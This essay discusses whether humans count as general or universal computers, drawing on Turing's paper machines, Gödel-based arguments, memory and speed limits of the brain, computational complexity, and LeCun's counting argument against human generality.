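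He meant this practically as well. Hardly any electronic computers existed in 1948, so a paper machine was often the only way to try out a program.

The same report describes the P-type machine, named after pleasure and pain, which has to acquire its rules. Its rule table starts mostly blank. When the machine reaches a situation that the table doesn't cover, it adds a random provisional rule and acts on it. A "pain" signal from the teacher erases all the provisional rules, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent.

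Turing wanted to train a P-type machine until it was universal. He found this hard when the machine had only its internal states for memory, because it first had to organise them. He succeeded when he gave it a tape as external memory. He did the work by hand, so his P-type machine was itself a paper machine. But the training disappointed him because it was so unlike teaching a child. He had to apply pain for thousands of moves to learn how the machine behaved before he could shape its behaviour. The experiment shows that a trainable system can become universal with a tape and a good teacher, but not that it would become universal on its own, since Turing knew from the start which table he wanted it to end up with.

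### Paper, time and mistakes

One can set out the argument for human universality as follows:

1. A person can follow any rule table, one line at a time.
2. The person has as much paper as the work requires.
3. The person has as much time as the work requires.
4. The person follows the rules reliably.
5. Therefore the person can carry out any computation.

The example makes the first premise hard to deny. A longer table takes longer to search, but each line is no harder to follow than in a short one. The other three premises are idealisations.

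Unlimited paper means only that the clerk can always get another sheet when the last one is full. A calculation that ends uses a finite number of squares, so the clerk never needs an infinite strip. In our universe the paper would eventually run out, and the blogger niplav (2024) concludes that a person is, strictly speaking, only a finite automaton. A laptop is also a finite automaton, so anyone who calls it universal despite its limited memory can say the same of a clerk with limited paper.

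The trouble with unlimited time is that clerks die. The unsettled clerk supplies a remedy, since someone else can pick up the slip and continue. A calculation could pass down through a family for centuries. But then no single person has carried it out, and what is universal is a line of people with a shared strip and a habit of obeying slips. (Hand calculation is also so slow that many short computer programs would keep such a family busy for longer than the human species has existed.)

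Reliability is the most interesting of the premises because more paper and time can make things worse by giving the clerk more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a clerk makes one mistake per 1,000 steps on average, at random. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%. Simply starting again is useless, because it would take about 22,000 attempts on average to get one run without a mistake, and the clerk wouldn't know which one it was. Dehaene quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's warning that errors accumulate in a long calculation and the later parts amplify the early ones.

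Checking makes long calculations much more reliable if it happens often. Suppose two clerks do every step separately, compare results, and redo the step whenever they disagree. A mistake survives only if both slip at the same step, which happens about once in a million steps. Their chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly is about 99%. With a third clerk, mistakes survive about once in a billion steps, and the chance of completing a million steps correctly is about 99.9%. Each extra clerk allows calculations about a thousand times as long, for a modest increase in work.

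These figures assume that the clerks make mistakes independently and compare their results perfectly. If a 7 looks like a 1, all three may misread it in the same way, and a fourth clerk will not help much. No fixed number of clerks can make an endless calculation reliable, but a team can make the risk of error in a calculation of any given length as small as it likes by adding independent checks. Written symbols also help, because the next clerk can still read a slightly crooked 1 and will write a fresh one. If clerks had to copy the exact length of a line instead, every copy would be a little off and the errors would build up.

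So a person with unlimited pencil and paper who checks their work carefully can run any procedure, as LeCun has already granted.

### Could a mind do more?

Some philosophers and scientists think Hassabis's comparison understates what people can do. If they are right, a mind can do things that no Turing machine can, even with unlimited tape.

The best-known argument starts from a theorem that Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that is consistent, meaning the rules never lead to a contradiction, and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, usually called G, that is true exactly if those rules don't prove it. If the rules proved G, they would have proved something false. If they are sound enough to avoid this, they can't prove G, so G is true.

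The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem refutes the idea that the mind is a machine. Any machine that produces mathematical truths by fixed rules has its own statement G that it can't prove, but a person who understands the theorem can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that the person isn't that machine, or any other machine one might propose. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later books, and concluded that something in the physics of the brain cannot be computed.

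The weak point in this argument is the assumption of consistency. A person can see that G is true if the machine's rules are consistent, but the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To outdo the machine, the person has to know that the rules are consistent. This may be reasonable for a few simple axioms, but it is far from clear that anyone could know it for a machine complicated enough to match everything a mathematician does. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared.

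Turing had already given a different reply in a 1947 lecture. Gödel's theorem and Turing's own results restrict machines that never make mistakes. Mathematicians make mistakes, and people still call them intelligent, so it is unfair to demand perfection only of machines. A machine that could also be wrong, and find out later, would escape the restriction. This answers Lucas's claim that people can do more than machines, because the theorem gives no reason to think that a fallible person can do more than a fallible machine. It doesn't prove that minds are machines.

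The Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every mechanical method, doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns what a person can do by rote, not what every conceivable physical system can do. Logicians have described an imaginary machine that does each step in half the time of the one before. It would finish infinitely many steps in twice the time of its first step, and could determine whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in general. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but the thesis doesn't rule it out.

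Hassabis treats the question as open and empirical. In a podcast interview, *The future of intelligence* (Hassabis and Fry, 2025), he mentions Penrose's belief in quantum effects in the brain and says that ordinary computers would never have them. He guesses that there is no such barrier: "Nobody's found anything in the universe that's non-computable so far." Penrose would need new physics in any case, because known quantum effects wouldn't be enough. A quantum computer may be much faster than an ordinary one at some tasks, but it can't compute anything that a Turing machine couldn't compute eventually.

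Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without relying on Gödel. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that the brain is a complex system, whose behaviour depends on its whole history and doesn't settle into stable averages, and that no mathematical model can predict such a system accurately. In their view, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires an accurate model, so they conclude that AGI is impossible. They also say that the brain and the mind "are not machines of any kind".

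Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that the job is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They speak of "any known type" of model and never prove that there can't be others. He also doubts that anybody needs a perfect model. For example, Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that. And something can have the same abilities as a brain without copying its workings, just as a pocket calculator can get the same sum right as the clerk by a very different method.

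Even if Lucas, Penrose or Landgrebe and Smith were right, the clerk could still follow any card. A mind that could do more than any Turing machine would be more general than Hassabis says, so their arguments don't support LeCun's view.

### How little it takes to be universal

A more awkward objection to Hassabis is that even very simple systems can be universal. In 1996, the computer scientist Yurii Rogozhin published a universal machine with only four states and six symbols, so its whole rule table fits on a postcard. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is even simpler. It is played on a grid of squares, each live or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. Given the right starting pattern on an unlimited grid, it can run any program.

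Niplav goes further and argues that even a tulip could serve as a universal computer. Under exactly the right conditions, it could grow in the right directions, knock things over, lift others with its roots and produce offspring to handle parts of the calculation. The clerk was also given a room with unlimited pens and paper, so the objection that whoever arranged the conditions did the real work isn't unique to the tulip. The tulip needs much more careful arrangements, which niplav calls "a difference in degree, not in kind".

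That may overstate what the tulip can do. A clerk can take a card written by a stranger, start work within minutes, and ask for another sheet when the strip runs out, while the gardener would need to foresee every gust of wind. If the amount of help matters, as it seems it should, people are much closer to being universal than tulips. But it is hard to say where the line falls. Niplav suspects that people have some weaker kind of generality that most other things lack, but doesn't know of any definition of it.

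The Game of Life is a better example than the tulip because nobody has to tend it. It is as universal as the clerk, but nobody thinks a grid of squares is generally intelligent. Universality therefore can't be what makes people intelligent, although an intelligent creature may find it very useful.

### Following a method and finding one

Hassabis argues from the ability to run procedures to the ability to learn anything computable. Turing did not take this step. In the 1948 report, he writes that an infant's mind must acquire both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. He considers turning a brain into a universal machine the most extreme form of discipline, but holds that discipline alone isn't enough for intelligence. He uses "initiative" for whatever else is needed.

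Following the card for adding one takes discipline. Suppose instead that the clerk has to write the card from some examples, such as 1011 becoming 1100 and 111 becoming 1000. Discipline would still be enough if the clerk tested every possible card of the same size, with a time limit on each test because some cards would keep the clerk going forever. Each of the six lines can have any of 18 entries (three symbols to write, two directions and three new slips), so there are 18^6, or about 34 million, cards. Testing one a minute, day and night, would take about 65 years. A person who understands carrying might write the card in ten minutes.

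Hassabis did say "given enough time", and with unlimited time, 65 years hardly matters. But no single learning method can learn everything computable, however long it runs. One example is the contrary sequence that caused trouble for Yampolskiy's definition, in which every digit is the opposite of the learner's prediction. The sequence is computable, but the learner will not be able to predict it even after a billion more years of data. If somebody gives the same learner a card with the rule for the sequence, however, it can write out as many digits as anyone wants.

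So a universal machine can run a procedure for every computable sequence, but it can't learn every computable sequence from examples. In theory, Hassabis's claim is therefore true only if "learning" includes being given the whole method by someone else. People learn much of what they know this way, including long division, and Turing thought that a whole culture does much of the searching for new methods. But whoever wrote the card still had to do the difficult part, which is finding the method.

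A person may not be a fixed method, because people change their approach, ask for help and grow bored with failure. This is Gödel's objection again. But if the changes of approach follow a rule, they are part of a larger method, which has its own contrary sequence. If they follow no rule, the comparison with a Turing machine no longer explains how people learn.

Contrary sequences are artificial and don't come up when people learn ordinary skills such as cooking. In the interview with Manyika, Hassabis also gives a better reason for optimism. Most things in nature, from cells to the orbits of planets, have stable structures that have survived over time, so they probably contain patterns that a neural network can learn. They discuss proteins as an example. An average protein could fold into roughly 10^300 shapes, far too many to try, but DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known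 structures which shapes were plausible. This argument depends on what the world is like and how well a particular learner suits it, not on universality.

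## What limited memory and speed do to that claim

Without paper, the clerk has to remember everything the calculation needs, and even with paper, the clerk has only a few decades to work. A person with unlimited paper and time is still universal in theory, but how much that tells us about actual people depends on how tight these limits are.

### The brain as a finite automaton

Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores memories mainly in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) multiply about 100 trillion synapses by about 5 bits for the strength of each, and get an upper limit of roughly 50 terabytes. Each bit has two possible values, so a store this size has at most 2^(500 trillion) possible states. That number has about 150 trillion digits but is finite, so a brain without paper is formally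 a finite automaton.

Memory is limited even if brains aren't digital. The voltage across a cell's membrane varies smoothly, so it can take infinitely many values, but a difference in voltage is useful as memory only if the brain can detect it later. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes how heat makes ion channels, the tiny protein valves that produce nerve signals, open and shut at random. Very small differences in voltage are lost in this noise, much as a reader would mix up two of Turing's symbols that differed by a speck of ink.

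A laptop is also a finite automaton. With a one-terabyte drive, it has a number of possible states about 2.4 trillion digits long, which is below Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the brain.

The formal result rules out very little that anyone would want to do. The concert hall counter went wrong because it ran out of states after a hundred people. Someone who had ten thoughts a second for a century, without sleeping, would have about 30 billion thoughts, which is too few to use up a brain's states. The limits that matter in practice are much tighter. People can use only a few items of information at a time, and they use them slowly.

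### Knowing a rule and having room to use it

Engineers call a laptop universal because its programs don't depend on the size of its memory. Somebody can plug in a bigger drive, and the same program will handle a bigger job. The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar idealisation about language in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is what they do with it on a given occasion, when memory is short and attention wanders. Sentences nested inside sentences show the difference:

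- The cake that the guest brought vanished.
- The cake that the guest that the host invited brought vanished.
- The cake that the guest that the host that the neighbours dislike invited brought vanished.

All three sentences use the same rule, which allows a clause after a noun and can be applied any number of times. Most people understand the first sentence immediately and are lost by the third. They have to remember each noun until they reach its verb, and the verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns. Deeper nesting means more nouns to remember, so any finite automaton fails at some depth, just as the counter failed at a hundred.

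With a pencil, however, anyone can work out the third sentence by starting in the middle and crossing off each noun with its verb: the neighbours dislike the host, the host invited the guest, the guest brought the cake, the cake vanished. The pencil supplies no grammar, so the reader seems to have known the rule already and lacked only the memory to apply it. By contrast, a notepad wouldn't help a tourist who has memorised forty sentences of Finnish to understand a new one, because the tourist has no rule to apply.

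This suggests that we can reasonably ignore a memory limit if extra storage alone would extend what someone can do, because the limit is then separate from the ability. The clerk meets this condition because the card for adding one works on a strip of any length.

It is less clear that unaided speakers pass. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater (1999) trained small neural networks on artificial languages with nested sentences, and the networks struggled more as the nesting deepened, much as people do. Christiansen and Chater had not given the networks an unlimited rule and then restricted their memory. The linguist Fred Karlsson (2007) searched for real examples of nesting in seven European languages and found none more than three deep in writing, and hardly any even two deep in speech. Perhaps the reader with the pencil is using a separate method, learned at school, rather than extending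 the ability used in listening. In that case, the unlimited ability belongs to the reader with a pencil, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right to be more doubtful about the brain alone.

### How much fits in mind

Psychologists measure short-term memory by reading out a list and asking people to repeat it. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, collected such measurements, which show that the amount of information people can hold depends on the kind of item. People can usually repeat seven decimal digits, which carry about 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in total. If 23 bits were the limit for every kind of item, people could repeat only two or three words picked at random from a list of 1,000, since each carries about 10 bits. They managed about five. The same limit would let them repeat 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each, but they managed only about nine.

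Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, meaning familiar units, however much information each one contains, so people can remember more by making bigger chunks. The psychologist Sidney Smith learned to do this with 0s and 1s. The sequence 101000100111001110, for example, is too long for most people to remember. If it is split into threes and each triplet is given a number from 0 to 7, so that 000 is 0, 001 is 1 and so on, it becomes 504716, which is easy. After a lot of practice with codes like this one, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits. Smith also tried the codes on 20 other people. They all improved after five or ten minutes of study, but by less than expected from the arithmetic, because they translated slowly and lost the next group while doing so.

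Seven is probably too high an estimate of short-term memory's own capacity. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that people in ordinary memory tests silently repeat and group the items, so their scores reflect these strategies as well as capacity. Researchers can prevent this by flashing a large array too briefly for anyone to group the items, or by making people repeat one word while the list is presented. Across many experiments of this kind, Cowan finds an average of three to five chunks, with individuals ranging from two to six. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, still use a figure of three or four. They cite experiments in which people who couldn't rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

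The figure is disputed. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of about eight for digits, six for concrete words, between four and five for colours, and one or two for shaded cubes. Some psychologists also doubt that memory has a fixed number of places. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a rival theory, in which people can store any number of items, but the more they store, the smaller each item's share of a common resource and the vaguer it becomes. Under either theory, someone who tries to hold twenty unrelated things in mind will lose most of the detail.

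How people get around the limit matters more to the question of generality than whether the limit is four or seven. Cowan thinks that forming a new chunk quickly requires holding all its parts in mind together, so a new chunk has about four parts at most. Once formed, it takes up only one place in memory and can become part of a bigger chunk. Expert chess players hold no more chunks than other players, but their chunks are larger. Each place can hold any kind of chunk, but chunks learned from chess don't help anyone follow a conversation in a new language. People therefore get around a limit that affects every task by learning things that help with only some tasks.

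A brain might also use its long-term memory as a tape. Competitors in memory contests imagine walking through a familiar place and leaving the items along the route, and Zheng and Meister report a record of 1,467 binary digits memorised in five minutes. A clerk with this skill could presumably lay out the tape along an imaginary street. But running a Turing machine also requires changing the symbols repeatedly without confusing the new ones with the old, which the contest doesn't test. So a highly trained brain may be able to imitate a Turing machine with a tape of perhaps a thousand squares, though nobody seems to have shown that it can.

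### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister mainly study speed. They measure it by working out how many different results a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which they can't predict.

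Slow fingers might explain the typing rate, so Zheng and Meister also look at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, after first studying it. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In one record attempt, the study phase lasted about 5.5 seconds, which gives just under 12 bits a second with hardly any movement. Other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so ten is only a rough estimate. Still, the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second, and a single nerve cell in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can transmit about ten.

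The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would make the rate far higher, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) shows how the estimate depends on what is included. In typing, hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, but hitting the same key slightly harder doesn't, although it would on a piano.

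The rate is also a poor measure of how much work goes into each result. A chess player who spends five minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, or about one bit a minute. A typist's rate is hundreds of times higher, but that doesn't mean the player is thinking hundreds of times more slowly. The rate does limit how fast a person can read instructions and write down results, which is most of what Turing's clerk does.

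### Fast brain, slow thought

Zheng and Meister are puzzled that people can pursue only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering them all at once would be an enormous advantage. A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the reason. Researchers have simulated a simple decision with 2,000 model neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. One possible explanation is that brains first evolved to steer an animal towards food, and an animal can be in only one place at a time.

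Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, in *The human Turing machine*, propose a mechanism that would combine a fast brain with slow thought. Its basic unit is a production, a rule that pairs a condition with an action, like a line on the clerk's card. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. The senses and working memory send signals to many groups of neurons at the same time. Each group represents one production.
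2. The activity of a group climbs faster if its condition fits the situation better, and the groups hold one another back.
3. The first group to reach a threshold wins and triggers its action. This may be a movement, a shift of attention or a change to working memory.
4. The change makes different conditions fit, and a new race begins.

Everything within a cycle happens in parallel, but the cycles run one after another, each taking about 100 to 250 milliseconds. Working memory serves as the tape. The threshold also stops small errors from building up, because a group either wins or loses, even when the competition is noisy. The clerk prevents errors from building up in the same way when he copies a crooked 1 as a clean 1.

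Much of the evidence comes from people doing two things in quick succession, such as pressing a key when they hear a tone and naming a colour when they see it. If the colour appears while they are still responding to the tone, they take longer than usual to name it, even though the two tasks use different senses and different muscles. In a related effect, people who have just spotted one target often miss a second that appears soon after.

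Recordings from animals are consistent with this. When monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting, the activity of certain neurons climbs to a fixed level just before the monkey responds, and it climbs more slowly when the judgement is harder. In another experiment, monkeys had to trace a curve to a coloured marker and then find a disc of the same colour. Recordings from one small area of the brain, the primary visual cortex, showed these operations happening in sequence. Cells there reacted to the picture after 41 milliseconds, showed the effect of the tracing by 192, and began to distinguish the disc at 435.

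The steps aren't completely separate. People who have to add 2 to a number and then compare the result with 5 seem to start comparing before they have finished adding. Cowan also mentions another explanation for the delays, a theory that people have no central limit and are simply scheduling their tasks to do them in the right order.

*A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) describes a later simulation, in which a network of neuron-like units counts from any starting number to any stopping number within its range. The network remembers the current count by strengthening a connection between the units for "count" and the units for that number, and the connection fades within a few hundred milliseconds. The team set all the parameters by hand and left how a brain might learn them to future work. Simulated neurons can therefore run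 a small program, but this doesn't show that a brain could run any program this way. Zylberberg and colleagues list programs nested inside other programs, the equivalent of the vanishing cake, among their open questions.

### Enough paper, too little time

Paper gives this slow process a much better tape, but it doesn't make the steps any faster. Suppose the clerk has to run a large language model, a neural network that produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. The network has 100 billion weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and each output takes roughly one multiplication per weight. At ten seconds per multiplication, a single output takes a trillion seconds, or about 31,700 years without a break. A hundred-word reply takes more than three million years. At 500 to a sheet, the weights alone would fill a stack of paper about 20 kilometres high.

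If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work as clerks, each would do only 12 or 13 multiplications per output. That would take about two minutes, plus the time needed to pass the slips around.

The clerk could probably have answered the original question in a few seconds without the network. Understanding a sentence also takes a great deal of computation, but the clerk's brain does most of it in parallel, across trillions of synapses. The clerk can't use any of that capacity to multiply the numbers on the card and has to work through them consciously, at a few steps a second. People are therefore extremely slow at running other machines' programs, even though their brains do some other jobs very quickly.

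Unlike a brain, a laptop runs a stranger's program on the same circuits and at about the same speed as its owner's. Hassabis calls both brains and AI models approximate Turing machines, which is a fair description of what they could compute eventually but misleading about what they could compute in a limited time.

### How quickly the work grows

Being slow by a constant factor is sometimes tolerable, because people can hire help or wait for a better machine. Slowness is worse when the amount of work grows very rapidly with the size of the problem.

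A host has a list of possible guests, some of whom are feuding. To find all the feuds, the host has to check every pair. Finding the largest group with no feuds is harder, and the obvious method is to check every possible group. The table assumes that a person takes ten seconds per check, though a large group would take longer, and that a computer does a billion checks a second.

| Guests | Pairs | All pairs by hand | Possible groups | All groups by hand | All groups by computer |
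|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 8 minutes | 1,024 | 3 hours | a millionth of a second |
| 20 | 190 | 32 minutes | about 1 million | 4 months | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 780 | 2 hours | about 1 trillion | 350,000 years | 18 minutes |
| 80 | 3,160 | 9 hours | about 10^24 | 4 × 10^17 years | 38 million years |

The number of pairs grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the number of guests. Here the power is two, so doubling the guest list roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of groups grows exponentially, because each additional guest doubles it. A computer a thousand times faster that tried every group could handle only ten more guests in the same time. Cleverer methods exist, but all known methods that always find the largest group still take exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists think no polynomial-time method exists.

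Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that this often matters more to philosophy than what is computable at all. One of his examples is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. In principle, such a table could contain a sensible reply for every point in a conversation of limited length, so anyone who feels that the machine wouldn't really be intelligent must be objecting to something else, most obviously the table's size. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^300 sequences of 100 words, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. On this view, a large part of what makes an answer intelligent is that a brain-sized machine can produce it.

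Aaronson's approach also helps with niplav's tulip. Philosophers have long worried that even a waterfall could count as playing chess, given a suitable code for translating its splashes into moves. Aaronson suggests asking whether a chess program would need less computation if it could consult the waterfall. If it wouldn't, the translator is computing the moves. A clerk easily passes a test like this, because giving the clerk the card and the strip saves someone else a lot of work.

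The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij applies computational complexity to psychology in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008). A theory might propose that people choose their friends, or interpret what they see, by finding the best of all possible combinations. If finding it would take exponential time, van Rooij argues, the theory can't be right as it stands, because brains have limited resources. Adding that people use a shortcut isn't enough if the shortcut gives different answers. It then computes a different function, which the theory should specify.

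The simplest version of the thesis would allow only polynomial methods, but van Rooij thinks this is too strict. Suppose the host has 80 possible guests and knows that leaving out five troublemakers would end all the feuds. Take any feuding pair. One of the two has to stay at home, so try both possibilities, and for each of them take another feuding pair. After five rounds there are at most 2^5, or 32, combinations to consider, instead of 10^24. The work still grows exponentially with the number of troublemakers, but that number is small. Van Rooij proposes that human abilities are like this, efficient as long as certain features of the situation stay small. (Intractability later became the basis of an argument by van Rooij and colleagues against the feasibility of AGI.)

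Complexity describes how the work grows as problems get larger, often in the worst case. The problems people meet are limited in size and aren't the worst possible, so complexity alone can't show that people are incapable of a task. But it does explain why "anything computable" is a poor guide to what anyone can do. People get by because their guest lists have few feuds, and they would be helpless with a list designed to be difficult.

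### Making good use of a small budget

If perfect answers are often out of reach, it seems unfair to define intelligence as always finding them. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) proposed a more attainable standard for AI in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Their standard, bounded optimality, applies to a program on a particular machine:

l* = the program l with the highest V(l, M, E), out of all the programs that M can run

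- M is the machine, with its actual speed and memory.
- E is the range of environments in which the machine has to work.
- V is how well the machine does there on average when it runs program l, with delays included.

One of their illustrations is a machine that sorts mail. If parcels fall off the end of the belt before the most accurate address-reading program finishes, a slightly less accurate program that finishes in time scores higher. If the belt speeds up, a different program may become the best, even though the addresses haven't changed.

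Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) bring the idea to human psychology in *Resource-Rational Analysis*. They start with the problem a mental ability solves, list the methods a brain could plausibly use, and look for the one that best balances the value of its results against the amount of thinking it takes. Then they compare that method's behaviour with what people do, and revise their assumptions if the two don't match.

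For example, people who don't know when George Washington became president often start from 1776, the year of American independence, and adjust upwards, but they tend to stop too soon. The right answer is 1789, so they start 13 years out. Suppose, for illustration, that each second of thought halves the remaining error, and that another second is worthwhile only if it removes more than two years of error. The first second removes 6.5 years and the next removes 3.25, so both are worthwhile. A third would remove only about 1.6, so it is best to stop after two seconds and answer 1786, even though that is wrong.

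Critics point out that a theorist who can freely choose how much time and memory thinking requires can make almost any mistake look sensible. Researchers can guard against this by measuring those requirements separately or by predicting behaviour in new situations. Finding the best method for a limited brain may also be an intractable problem, so evolution and practice may have found only fairly good ones.

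A faster brain would need more energy. Scientific American reports that the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest. Doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals, doubles the energy it uses but makes the signals only about 40% faster. Slow thought may therefore itself be a reasonable compromise.

### What the limits say about generality

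The fact that people do so much with so little doesn't show that they are generally intelligent, because a program can be bounded-optimal without being general. LeCun's $30 chess gadget might be running the best possible chess program for its chip. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, which program is bounded-optimal depends on the range of environments, E, so if E contains only chess, the best program is a chess program.

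Limited resources can lead to generality in people as well as limit it, depending on the tasks their brains have had to handle. A machine with little memory should specialize if it will always face the same few tasks. If nobody can predict its tasks, it can't store a program for each, and the best use of its memory is probably a method for learning new ones. Zheng and Meister estimate that the human genome contains at most 0.8 gigabytes, which leaves no room for separate instructions on flying planes, solving equations and everything else people have learned to do.

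Limited memory and speed also make it important to distinguish being able to learn any one task from being able to learn all of them. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in information at the rate of a champion card memoriser, day and night for a hundred years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Within that limit, a person might be able to become a surgeon, a violinist or a judge, but not all three.

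The better evidence for specialisation is that human speed is uneven. An old home computer is slow at everything, which doesn't make it a specialist. People recognise a face in a fraction of a second but may need ten seconds for a multiplication, even though multiplication takes so little machinery that a pocket calculator can do it. Their brains evidently devote far more resources to some kinds of work than to others. When LeCun says that people are bad at chess, he means that they search a tree of moves largely through slow, one-at-a-time thought, while a computer can examine millions of positions a second. Experts partly make up for this by specialising further, spending thousands of hours learning chess patterns.

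## Whether the number of possible problems shows that people are specialised

LeCun also makes a mathematical argument that people are specialised. He compares the number of visual tasks that could exist with the number a brain could perform.

### A million fibres

The optic nerve carries signals from one eye to the brain along about a million fibres. In AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, an extract from a 2019 interview, LeCun simplifies by treating each fibre as active or inactive. The eye then sends a million bits at any moment, like a picture of a million black or white dots.

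A yes-or-no task, such as spotting a dog, is a function that pairs every possible picture with a yes or a no. These functions are easier to count when there are fewer fibres:

| Fibres | Possible pictures | Yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

Two fibres can send four pictures: both off, only the left on, only the right on, or both on. Each picture has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16, functions. Every extra fibre doubles the number of pictures, and every extra picture doubles the number of functions. With a million fibres, the number of pictures is 301,030 digits long, and that number is only the exponent in the number of functions. (The transcript of the interview gives the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is really the number of pictures.)

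In his reply to Hassabis on X, LeCun allowed the brain 100 trillion synapses with 32 bits each, or 3.2 × 10^15 bits in total. Those bits have 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible settings. A brain with fixed settings gives one answer to each picture, so it performs one function, and brains can't represent more functions than they have settings. The number of settings is enormous, but its exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent for the number of possible functions has 301,030. LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

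Thirty-two bits per synapse is generous, since Zheng and Meister allowed only about 5, but the difference hardly affects the argument. One way to perform any function is to store a table with a one-bit answer for every picture. On LeCun's figures, a brain has room for this table if there are at most 51 fibres. With 5 bits per synapse, the limit drops to 48, and both limits are far below a million fibres.

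### Every computer fails the same test

A laptop with a one-terabyte drive can store the full table of a yes-or-no function for at most 42 fibres. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, point out that with more than 260 inputs, describing a typical yes-or-no function takes more bits than there are atoms in the universe. So a computer that stored one bit in each of those atoms could also represent only an infinitesimal fraction of LeCun's functions.

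The argument therefore can't show that people are more specialised than other finite systems. LeCun might accept this, since he objects to calling anything general. But if a universe-sized computer is "ridiculously specialised", we learn nothing specific about people by calling them that too.

The argument also depends on people's memory being limited. Each function on a million fibres is computable, because Turing's clerk could look up the picture in a table with 2^1,000,000 lines. With unlimited paper and time, a person could compute any of these functions if somebody else supplied the table.

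### What the missing functions are like

You could make a typical one of LeCun's functions by tossing a coin for every possible picture and writing down "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Two photographs of the same dog that differ by a single pixel may get different answers. The answers follow no rule, so the only way to describe the function is to list them all.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how rare the exceptions are. There are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so at most one function in 1,024 has a description 11 or more bits shorter than its table. Each further bit of shortening halves that limit.

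A brain's inability to perform most of these functions doesn't show that people are specialised, because most of the functions have no pattern to learn. The only way to set such a task is to list the answer for every input. A student or machine that had seen the answers for a billion pictures would still have to guess the next one.

About 2^1,000,000 problems can be stated in a million bits, which is about 20,000 words of ordinary text. That is far fewer than LeCun's estimate of 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible settings for a brain, so a brain could have a different setting for each of these problems.

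Once we leave out the problems that nobody could state, the number of possible problems no longer shows that people are specialised. This doesn't mean people can solve all the remaining problems. A brain may be unable to reach the right setting, and some problems that are easy to state, such as playing Go perfectly, take an impossible amount of work.

### Are the other problems a blind spot?

LeCun replies that if we count only the problems people can state, we will naturally find that people can deal with most of them. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him: "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". Goldfeder and colleagues likewise say that people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

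In the 2019 interview, LeCun gives the example of a box of gas. People can measure its pressure, volume and temperature, which simple equations connect. But these numbers leave out nearly all the information about the gas, which is the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call the missing information entropy. LeCun suggests that the molecules might be moving in a strongly structured way that people aren't "wired to perceive".

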